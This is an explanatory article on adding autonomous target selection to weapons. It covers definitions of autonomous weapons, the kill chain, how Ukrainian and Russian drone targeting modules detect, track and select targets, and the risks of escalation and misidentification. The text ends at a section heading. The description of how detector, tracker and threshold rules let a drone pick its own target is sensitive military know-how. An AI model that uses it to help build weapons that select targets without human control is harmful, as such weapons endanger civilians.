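# Autonomous target selection as an add-on to weapons: command, control and escalation

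## What does it mean for a weapon to select its own target?

Autonomous target selection is a weapon's ability, once a person has activated it, to use its own sensor data to choose what to attack, without a person choosing that target. A weapon that can both choose and attack a target in this way is an autonomous weapon. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, and newspapers call it a "killer robot", though it need not be a robot in the ordinary sense. A sea mine can qualify, while a drone under full remote control does not. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

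*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the ability to select targets rests mainly on software. Armed forces can therefore try to add it to weapons they already own. This raises questions about who commands such a weapon, who is accountable when it hits the wrong target, and whether it could widen a war against the wishes of every government involved.

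### The steps of an attack

Military planners break an attack into a sequence they often call the kill chain: find, fix, track, select, engage, assess. In NATO doctrine, the fourth step is "target", and "exploit" comes before "assess". If a crew sends a small drone with a camera and a warhead to attack a self-propelled gun somewhere along the edge of a wood, a person or a machine could perform any of these steps.

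| Step | What has to happen | If a person does it | If software does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target | The pilot spots a shape in the video | The software flags every vehicle-like shape |
| Fix | Establish what and where it is | The pilot zooms in, recognises a gun barrel and reads off the position | The software scores the shape against a stored pattern and computes the position |
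| Track | Keep hold of it while it or the drone moves | The pilot keeps the camera on it | The software follows the object from frame to frame |
| Select | Settle on this object and not the truck beside it | The pilot or a superior decides | The software takes the best match above a set threshold |
| Engage | Steer to the object and detonate | The pilot flies the drone in | The software steers the last stretch |
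| Assess | Establish whether the attack worked | A second crew studies footage from another drone | The software compares images from before and after |

A drone whose software handles every step except target selection is not an autonomous weapon. If a pilot chooses which gun to attack, for example, the drone has not selected its own target, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

Even when the drone does select a target, it does less of the work than the word "select" suggests. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) describes selection in NATO practice as a long process of filtering. Governments define which sets of targets planners may consider. Staffs then locate and describe candidates, test the intelligence behind them, check that each is a lawful military objective, and rank those that remain. Just before the strike, the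 crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a target appears too late for the full process, crews apply the same criteria in a compressed form, which includes the find-fix-track sequence.

An autonomous weapon enters the targeting process near the end. People still decide which types of target it may attack, and where and when it may attack them. They also build the target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or radar signal that the weapon treats as a target, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then determines whether a particular object fits the profile. Staff can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. Deciding whether a detected object is a launcher or an ice-cream van, Sari's example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), is a separate judgement that no one can make until the object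 appears.

Much other military AI falls outside the category because it does not carry out attacks. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures, and Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. At least one human decision comes between the output of such decision-support systems and a strike, though Sari concedes that automation may reduce that decision to confirming the system's output.

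### Three definitions and where they part

The US Defense Department, in Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The department expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same terms in a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, describing systems that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention".

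The Pentagon and Red Cross definitions differ on weapons that choose targets within a group a person has selected. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each one uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out a vehicle, without a person choosing which. Work explains that the Pentagon treats the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. On a plain reading of the Red Cross wording, each submunition selects and engages a target by itself.

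The third definition comes from government experts working in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026 they agreed on a characterisation of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems in a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The characterisation, as quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), requires that a system be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its human operator, and that the engagement "results in loss of life".

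Neither the Pentagon nor the Red Cross includes death in its definition. The Geneva experts' draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also covered weapons that an army could use without killing anyone. Now that the main sentence mentions loss of life, a government might argue that the definition excludes weapons built to destroy equipment. The chair of the talks tried to prevent that reading before the experts adopted their report by consensus. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair states for the record that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever it was designed for. Lundgren and Wood find the result too broad, since many weapons designed only to attack equipment can also kill, for instance when debris falls on an inhabited area.

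The Geneva wording also includes the verb "identify", which the other two lack. The experts' provisional text of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), had "identify and/or select"; they dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Because the final version joins all three verbs with "and", a state could claim that a token human role in identification takes its weapon out of the category. This concern is one reason Sari urged the experts to return to "select and engage". On groups of targets, Geneva is close to the Pentagon. The chair distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have selected and a class of objects within which the weapon selects targets. A weapon that searches within a class still falls under the characterisation.

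Some definitions require much more of a machine. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood reject this approach because it excludes existing weapons from the debate. They also reject definitions that require a machine to alter its own programming, since such a machine would be unlikely to pass the legal review that every new weapon needs. But they concede that the broad definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, combat dogs. They therefore keep it as a base, restrict it to machines, and then specify for each weapon what it may attack and under what conditions. These details matter more than the label for questions of command and escalation, because the label covers weapons as different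 as a gun that fires at missiles over open sea and a drone that searches a town for vehicles.

### From autopilot to full autonomy

If an autopilot flies the drone at the edge of the wood to a point on the map, that is navigation, and the pilot still chooses the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the gun on the screen and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight. Fire-and-forget missiles have long worked this way, including the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile, which first saw combat in 1958. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has identified the target.

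Under human approval, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", the drone searches the wood, proposes the gun as a target and waits for a person to authorise the attack. Under human supervision, with a human "on the loop", the drone attacks unless a person stops it. The American Patriot and Aegis air defences have had such a mode since the 1980s, for raids too large for their operators to handle, and crews can quickly take back control when friendly aircraft are nearby. Under full autonomy, the crew launches the drone into an area, it completes the attack and nobody can intervene.

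Under the US definition, the supervised drone and the fully autonomous one are both autonomous weapons. Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating the weapon, and as autonomous if the weapon chooses the target after a person activates it. A crew can move the same hardware from one class to the other by changing its mode, so an outsider who inspects a launcher or drone may learn little about how its owner uses it.

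### An old function

Weapons with autonomous functions predate modern AI. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among them, since a mine, once armed, explodes when something sets off its trigger. Its target profile may be just a weight on a pressure plate. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was far more selective. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water, and its sonar ignored surface ships and responded only to submarines. Work rates the danger of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

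The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Sari writes that it searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. It performs every step in the table above, within a small space around the ship and against objects that are almost always military.

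Israel's Harpy extended autonomous target selection from defence to attack. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before diving onto its target. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. When Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed the field in 2017, loitering weapons were the only offensive type they knew of that could find and attack targets autonomously. Most of the other weapons with this ability were defences under human supervision. Armies meant them to fire by themselves only when people had too little time to respond, which is also when a supervisor has the least chance to object.

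In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared mistaken attacks as the search grew wider or longer. A data link to keep a person involved would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

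### What image recognition adds

A Harpy can only find a target that is transmitting, but a weapon with image recognition doesn't need a transmission. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode that uses image recognition. Before a mission, software learns what types of target look like, and it later compares images from the bomb's camera with what it learned. In principle, anything with a recognisable appearance can become a target profile, including a parked truck or a person.

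A vehicle's outline is also weaker evidence of a lawful target than the signal from an enemy air-defence radar, which comes close to proving the fact that makes the radar lawful to attack. As Sari points out in the Lieber Institute piece, the software works from visual features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. The Harpy has a cue to abort when the radar goes silent, but a gun whose crew has just abandoned it looks much the same to a camera as it did a minute earlier.

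Automatic defences have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, but Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings. Work expects the same technology to help, because better recognition could prevent some of the misidentifications that people now make. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the performance of automatic target recognition fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Software has improved a great deal since, but recognising targets in a wood or a town is still harder than on open sea.

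### Command and control, and three kinds of escalation

Command and control means the people, authority and communications through which armed forces decide on, order and stop the use of force. It includes the officer who may approve a strike, the rules on who may approve what, and the radio link that carries an order to cease fire. With autonomous target selection, a commander who used to choose targets during an attack instead sets operating limits before it, and may have no link through which to change them.

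Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government intends it, as when it bombs a previously spared port to force concessions. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line that the other side holds but the actor did not foresee. For example, an air force might destroy radars to protect its bombers, unaware that the enemy needs them for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event that no one with authority ordered, such as a malfunction that sends a missile into a neutral country.

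Autonomous weapons make inadvertent escalation harder to distinguish from accidental escalation. Suppose a commander sends radar-seeking munitions into an area and one of them destroys an early-warning radar. If the radar matched the target profile and the munition worked as designed, the commander ordered the attack without foreseeing what it would hit, and any escalation is inadvertent. If a software fault carried the munition outside its permitted area, the escalation is accidental. The government that lost the radar may be unable to tell from the wreckage which of these happened, or to rule out a deliberate attack on the radar.

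## Can target selection be added to any weapon?

Engineers enable an existing weapon to select targets by fitting it with a targeting module, which consists of a sensor, a small computer and software. Ukraine and Russia both put such modules on mass-produced drones. Most steer a drone onto a target that its pilot has picked, but a few also pick the target. The hardware costs from about fifty dollars to several hundred. Adding target selection only works if the weapon can sense its target, steer towards it and stay near it long enough to do both, and many weapons can't.

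### How a targeting module works

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It describes a typical module as a chip loaded with software, sometimes with its own camera, and usually smaller than a bar of soap. Modules are most often fitted to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching video from the front camera.

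The camera sends images, often 30 or more a second, to a detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The detector scans each image for shapes that resemble the classes it has learned, such as "tank" or "truck", draws a box around each one and scores how closely it matches. A tracker follows one boxed object from image to image while both the object and the drone move. Guidance software steers the drone by the position of the box, so when the box drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left. A rule determines what has to happen before the drone attacks. It may require the pilot to mark the object or to confirm one that the detector has proposed, or it may let the drone attack anything that scores above a threshold.

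The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this sequence to CSIS with its TFL-1 module. The pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed part of the video and flipped a switch, a red square closed around the truck, and the module took over. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept correcting the target's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a similar test in a field outside Kyiv, where the pilot locked the drone onto an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The module can take over for about the last 500 metres of a flight. Both tests showed terminal guidance, because a person chose the vehicle.

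A tracker can follow an object that the software hasn't recognised. It can follow a patch of the picture that the pilot has identified as an enemy truck. The VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian module, locks onto whatever point the pilot selects. It usually brings the drone to the right vehicle but can't guarantee a hit on a particular part of it, such as a tank's thin armour.

Automatic target recognition is much older than these modules. Boulanin and Verbruggen date it to the 1970s and say it compares sensor readings with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, or the sound of a submarine. In 2017 they thought it unlikely that armed forces would soon put machine learning into deployed weapons. Developers were short of training data, much of it classified, and nobody could be sure how a trained network would respond to something unlike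 its training examples.

The war in Ukraine eased the shortage of data. Ukraine's defence ministry built a large labelled collection of military images, and it lets vetted companies train their software on parts of it in a protected environment. Companies also found that small models trained on small datasets were good enough for many tasks and ran on cheap chips. A network's behaviour is still hard to predict. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers, warns that black-box software and AI components make performance unknown in untested scenarios.

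### From following a target to choosing one

Adding target selection to a weapon that can already follow a chosen object may require only a small change to its code. With terminal guidance, the pilot tells the tracker which object to follow. Target selection replaces the pilot's choice with the detector's highest-scoring object, and the tracker and guidance software can stay as they are.

Some modules already contain most of what autonomous target selection requires. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), a Ukrainian report that relays an article in *Le Monde*, the TFL-1 has three modes: manual tracking, AI guidance, and a mode that adds a second neural network for use against vehicles. The ZIR kit, from another Ukrainian company, detects targets and locks onto them from a kilometre away. According to CSIS, the classes it can identify include infantry,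 tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. If such a kit chose its own targets, somebody would have to specify which of those classes it may attack, and including minivans by mistake would allow it to attack any minivan it detected.

Recognition has to be far more reliable when software chooses the target than when a pilot does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone sent to find a self-propelled gun at the edge of a wood searches an area containing one gun and 200 other objects of similar size, such as trucks, tractors, wrecks and sheds. Its detector recognises the gun 90 per cent of the time and mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for a gun. On average it flags 0.9 guns and 4 other objects (200 × 0.02), so only about 18 per cent of the objects it flags are guns (0.9 ÷ 4.9). For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate of false matches would have to fall fortyfold,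 from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. If a pilot has already marked the gun, the other objects hardly matter, because the tracker only has to avoid jumping from the gun to something beside it.

The same arithmetic is why operating limits matter so much. If a commander confines the search to a field with only 10 other objects, the detector wrongly flags 0.2 of them on average, and about four in five of its flags are right without any change to the software. But the commander has to know roughly what is in the field, because a detector that performs well on bare steppe can perform badly in a village a week later.

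Better recognition may also require better hardware. An engineer in the Ukrainian brigade Nemesis, which bought 100 TFL-1 modules, said recognizing people confidently requires more powerful cameras. Software cannot recover detail the camera didn't capture, and many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and dependable.

The Fourth Law's progress suggests that adding target selection is harder than swapping one module for another. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the same simple image-recognition tools let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a person. The company's five-stage plan starts with terminal guidance, followed by automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellite signals, and automatic take-off and landing. Ukrainian pilots have used the TFL-1 since March 2025, according to the drone news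 site DroneXL. Twenty-one months later, the company was still testing its modules for full autonomy, according to Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026). Technical difficulty may not be the only reason, since Ukrainian forces have also preferred to have a person decide whether to attack.

By 2025 engineers had made drones that could select targets, but most units were still flying drones without this ability. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets, and people to retrain the software for new surroundings. However, Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in an autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone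 killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. In 2026 Ukraine also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

### Modules in service

CSIS put the price of a TFL-1 at $50 to $100. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that in September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy announced a version of its ten-inch FPV drone with the module already installed, at $448. The Fourth Law says the module adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a drone. At CSIS's price, the module makes up 11 to 22 per cent of the $448, so the company's figure looks a little low, but the added cost is small either way.

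The TFL-1 module is separate from the airframe, so different manufacturers can use it. Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* describes a drone that the company Ukrainian Armor designed around a 60 mm mortar round, with a TFL-1 to guide its final approach. The Kolibri 10 Advance, from TAF Industries, uses the same module to lock onto targets up to 1,000 metres away that are moving at up to 80 km/h. The Kolibri's makers have given its range as more than 40 km, and elsewhere as 15 to 30 km depending on warhead weight. DroneXL treats the higher figure as a maximum because neither company has published test data for a loaded drone.

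The number of drones fitted with AI has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine built about 2 million drones of all kinds, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features. By 2026 factories were fitting modules from The Fourth Law (TFL) to tens of thousands of drones a month, according to reporting that DroneXL cites. When TFL merged with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras, Tech.eu reported that their AI and cameras were on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers. That total counts cameras as well as modules, so the number of drones that can steer themselves onto a target is probably smaller.

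How much the module improves a drone's chance of hitting its target is uncertain. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold increase in successful strikes. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* notes that this estimate comes from the manufacturers, who give no details of their testing. CSIS reports a rise in the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation in general, based on interviews with users and makers rather than a controlled trial.

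One unit that used the TFL-1 hit the chosen target with all of its first 10 launches, including targets in places where terrain blocked the radio signal. A pilot in another unit, the Nemesis brigade, reported that about half of 20 launches succeeded. With samples this small, ten hits in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70 per cent, and ten in twenty with anything from about 27 to 73 per cent, so differences in weather, jamming and targets could account for the gap. Both figures measure how often a drone reached an object that a pilot had already picked, not how well it could select targets itself. A module could reach the picked object every time and still be unable to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

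Skynode, from the software company Auterion, also works with drones that other companies make. It is a miniature computer with a camera, a radio and Auterion's software, and it can convert a manually piloted drone into one that tracks a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Under a Pentagon contract, Auterion agreed to send Ukraine 33,000 of these kits, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began to deliver 50,000 Shrike drones with a version called Skynode S, paid for by the German government. As with the TFL-1, a person chooses the target. The operator designates it through the drone's camera, and the drone then flies into it without satellite navigation or a radio link (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*).

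Russia has built its modules around the Jetson Orin, a palm-sized civilian computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells to students, developers and start-ups, with versions starting at $249. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons: the Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing strike drone; the V2U, a loitering munition with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres; the MS001, an upgraded version of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone; and the S-71M Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile.

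The same computer supports degrees of autonomy ranging from helping an operator in the last phase of a flight to searching for and selecting a target independently, according to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that Russia's earlier AI-guided drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target. The drones that Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, one of which killed three civilians, did not need this confirmation.

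The evidence is weaker for the MS001. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* quotes the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov, who wrote in 2025 that it can "see, analyze, decide, and strike without external commands". Klochkov was describing an enemy weapon from wreckage. A recovered computer proves that the drone could run recognition software, but does not by itself prove that Russian crews let that software choose targets.

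### Sauer's claim that almost any weapon will do

In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) argued that almost any weapon system "can conceivably be endowed with autonomous functions". This claim rests on treating autonomy as a function rather than a type of weapon, which is why Phalanx counts as autonomous although it predates modern AI. Sauer expected autonomy to spread rapidly through existing military hardware because people can copy software at almost no cost and steal it through cyberattacks. He added that nobody can tell from the outside how far a particular system depends on human input.

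Much of what has happened since supports this. Civilian technology has moved easily into weapons. The American company Skydio developed its object-tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes, then adapted it for the reconnaissance drones it sends to Ukraine. Azhnyuk's previous company made cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. Training has also become shorter. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

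But Sauer says that adding autonomy comes down mainly to software "provided that the platform in question contains the necessary sensors and actuators" (actuators are the parts that move or steer it). A cheap FPV drone already has both, because its pilot needs a camera and full control of its flight, but an ordinary artillery shell has neither.

Even on drones, installing a module for the first time takes work. The makers of the ZIR kit supply ready-made settings for standard quadcopters with propellers of 7 to 10 inches. For fixed-wing drones, they supply the wiring and components but leave the drone manufacturer to solve problems such as balance and camera placement. Adapting the kit to a new drone takes several weeks to a month. Once a module is installed, changes are quick. Users can update the TFL-1, for example, in minutes. An update could therefore add target selection to a drone bought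 for terminal guidance, if its camera and computer were good enough.

This possibility also supports Sauer's second claim. A Shrike that waits for its operator to designate a target would look the same on the ground as a Shrike with software that chooses its own. Examining the computer can reveal more. The modules that Ukrainian investigators recovered from Russian drones were unencrypted, so they could read the code listing the classes of object the drone had been trained to attack. Ukrainian companies encrypt their own software partly to prevent this kind of examination. Such an inspection only establishes what the weapon could do at the time, since its owner can load different software the next day.

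An outside inspection is more useful for ruling out target selection than for confirming it. If a munition has no sensor that could detect a target, it can't select one by itself, whatever software its owner writes. This slightly limits the second claim and matters for any treaty that relies on inspectors.

### Six weapons compared

Sauer's condition concerns sensors and steering. A weapon that selects targets also needs time near them, a target it can recognise, and enough testing for its owner to know how often it will be wrong. The table applies these requirements to six common weapons in their ordinary form.

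| Weapon | Suitable sensor | Steering | Time near the target | Recognisable target | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle with a computerised sight | Camera in the sight | None, since the shooter aims | As long as the shooter keeps aiming | A drone against the sky is easy, a fighter among civilians very hard | Cheap to repeat |
| Artillery shell | None | None | Seconds | Armoured vehicles, for special shells only | Each shot destroys the shell |
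| Small drone | Camera | Full | Minutes | Vehicles in clear view; people are harder | Cheap and frequent |
| Cruise missile | Radar or camera on some types | Full | Minutes in the area, seconds over one spot | Ships at sea and large fixed sites | Few, costly flights |
| Torpedo | Sonar | Full | Minutes | Submarines and ships, by sound | Costly, and sea conditions vary |
| Ballistic missile | None on most types | Little after the engines stop | Seconds | Fixed sites, by position only | Very few flights |

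**Rifle sight.** SMASH, a sight from the Israeli company Smartshooter, weighs about 740 grams and fits most existing firearms. It tracks an object that the shooter has marked and helps to time the shot. The Israeli army claims that it quadruples the chance of a hit. Even if the sight selected a target by itself, the shooter would still have to point the rifle.

A motorised mount removes this obstacle. The American company AimLock sells "Core Targeting Modules" and markets systems based on them for rifles, machine guns, grenade launchers and missiles, according to Shephard's *Why is the defence market 'exploding exponentially for autonomous targeting capabilities?*. This is a vendor's description, and AimLock calls at least one of its gun mounts semi-autonomous. A rifle on such a mount could in principle select targets, but it has become a small gun turret, and the mount is larger and more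 complicated than the rifle. Guided bullets do little to change this. In 2012 the American laboratory Sandia announced a prototype bullet that could steer itself, but it followed a laser spot, so someone still had to point the laser at a target.

Armies can screw a guidance kit onto the nose of an ordinary 155 mm artillery shell. The kit uses satellite navigation and small fins to steer the shell towards coordinates. It is a true add-on, but it does not let the shell select targets, because the shell cannot detect what is at the coordinates when it arrives.

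Some shells can select targets. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS each release two submunitions, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at an object that matches an armoured vehicle, much as the submunitions of the CBU-105 bomb do. Their manufacturers designed them to do this, with electronics that survive being fired from a gun. An army can't convert its plain shells with a software update. It can instead move the explosive to a different vehicle, as Ukrainian Armor did when it built a drone around a mortar round. The drone supplies the camera and steering that the round lacked.

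**Small drone.** The claim holds best for small drones. Their remaining weakness is recognizing targets. CSIS names decoys, camouflage, fog, snow, darkness and dense towns as the main obstacles, and Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their models as Russian units change how they hide their equipment. But small drones are the easiest of the six weapons to test. The Fourth Law flies test drones every day and uses a simulator for unusual situations that it can't safely test on the battlefield. Measuring an error rate of one in a thousand properly would take several thousand trials, which is feasible with a $448 drone but not with a large missile.

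A cruise missile has wings or fins and flies for a long time, so a camera module is a plausible addition. The S-71M has a range of up to 300 km and carries a 250 kg bomb as its warhead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* suggests that the missile's Jetson Orin computer could recognise images and pass the result to a separate guidance system. This is inferred from the parts, and Ukraine's military intelligence reported only that the computer may have been used for AI guidance.

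Older missiles in this class already select targets without a new computer. Many anti-ship missiles carry a radar that switches on near the expected position of a ship and locks onto what it finds. Lundgren and Wood note that anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals, already fit the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. A strong radar signal or a ship on open water is a much simpler target than one building among many. A fast missile also has only one or two chances to recognise its target, while a drone can often circle and look again.

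**Torpedo.** Torpedoes have used sonar to home on ships and submarines since the Second World War, and the CAPTOR mine already selected its own targets, so a modern module would improve an existing ability. Sound travels far in water and a submarine's noise can be distinctive, but temperature, depth and salinity change what a sonar receives, and the target may release decoys. Recordings of an opponent's newest submarines are scarce and secret, so the shortage of training data that Boulanin and Verbruggen described in 2017 is likely to last longer for submarines than it did for trucks and tanks, which drones film every day.

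**Ballistic missile.** A ballistic missile's engines burn only in the first minutes of flight. After that, an ordinary warhead follows an arc set by its speed and gravity, and it arrives at several kilometres per second. It has no sensor for finding a target and almost no ability to change course, so recognition software would be no use to it. A few types have warheads that can manoeuvre. The American Pershing II of the 1980s corrected its aim by comparing a radar picture of the ground with a stored one, but planners had fixed the target in advance. China designed the DF-21D to hit ships, so its warhead has to find a moving vessel in the final part of its descent. This comes close to target selection, but it requires a purpose-built warhead and sensor.

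Sauer's "almost any" is too broad for individual munitions. It fits vehicles that already carry a sensor and can steer, including the drones that now cause many of the deaths in Ukraine. It fits even better if "weapon system" means more than the object that explodes, as it commonly does among specialists.

### Where the weapon ends

Boulanin and Verbruggen define a weapon system as everything an attack needs, including launch vehicles, sensors, fire-control computers and communication links, which may be on several platforms. On that definition, whether a weapon can select targets depends on the whole system rather than the shell alone. A gun battery has sensors, time and a recognisable target if it has a drone overhead and a computer that turns the drone's images into firing orders, even though its shells have none of these.

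One objection to the whole idea of an add-on is that autonomy may belong to a network rather than to a single weapon. Sauer quotes the legal scholar Maya Brehm, who observed that some components of an autonomous weapon are intangible and others may be far apart, so it is "far from clear" where and when such a weapon begins and ends. Lundgren and Wood describe a related view, common in modern armed forces, that military power comes from the interaction of many systems and not from any one of them. If autonomy belongs to the network, buying a module for a drone does not by itself create an autonomous weapon.

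In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT reconnaissance drone about 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it located a battery of Russian Buk air-defence missiles. The drone sent back the coordinates, and a HIMARS launcher struck the battery with rockets guided to those coordinates. If software had recognised the battery and fired the launcher without anyone's approval, the combined system would have selected the target, even though the rockets were unmodified. A ballistic missile unsuited to carrying a target-selection module could become part of an autonomous system in the same way.

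Sauer's comparison of a frigate and a tank suggests that target selection depends little on the design of the missile or shell, because it takes place in the fire-control system in both cases. A frigate's combat direction system selects incoming missiles and fires at them, and Sauer considers this compatible with human control if the crew uses it briefly and on open sea. For an AI-assisted tank gun in a city, by contrast, a person with a clear view of the situation would have to trigger every shell. Ukrainian companies already sell recognition software for gun turrets on trucks and ground robots, which puts selection in the fire-control system on a smaller scale.

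The network objection has less force for the weapons that have spread fastest. A TFL-1 or a Skynode is designed to let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut it off. The camera, computer, steering and warhead are all on board. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about half a dozen, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. However the flight was planned, each drone could make its final choice of target without a network. US policy also recognises that a single munition can have this ability. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and expressly includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

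Even when a drone attacks alone, someone must first decide where to send it, often using information from reconnaissance drones and from Delta, the digital map on which Ukrainian units share enemy positions. Long-range attacks need far more preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has struck Russian oil refineries, described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that set out the flight minute by minute. Autonomy is a small part of a Lyutyi attack, and operators still control the final approach largely by hand.

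The software needs continuing support as well. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings before its software can recognise a new type of drone. Modules that recognise vehicles similarly need new images whenever an enemy adds nets, branches or metal cages to its trucks. An army can bolt a module onto a compatible drone in an afternoon, but keeping the module accurate takes a supply of recent images, people to label them, and a way to distribute updates. The Ukrainian defence ministry's dataset serves this purpose, as does its engineers' separate test collection, which includes tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

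Target selection is an add-on for a short-range drone, because a buyer can install it and the drone can use it on its own. For artillery and long-range missiles, it is closer to a change in the command network and may not alter the weapon. Well-organised armies have an advantage because modules need support, but others can use them too. The makers of the ZIR kit trained their model on open-source data, and many Ukrainian companies start from recognition software that anyone can download.

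## What mistakes does a weapon make when it selects targets?

A weapon that selects its own targets can attack the wrong object, attack the right kind of object when doing so is unlawful, or fail to notice a target. These errors become more common when the surroundings look unlike the pictures used to train the software, and an enemy can cause them with decoys and disguises. How often they happen depends on where a commander sends the weapon as well as on how good its software is. In two unusually well documented cases, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

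### Wrong object, wrong moment

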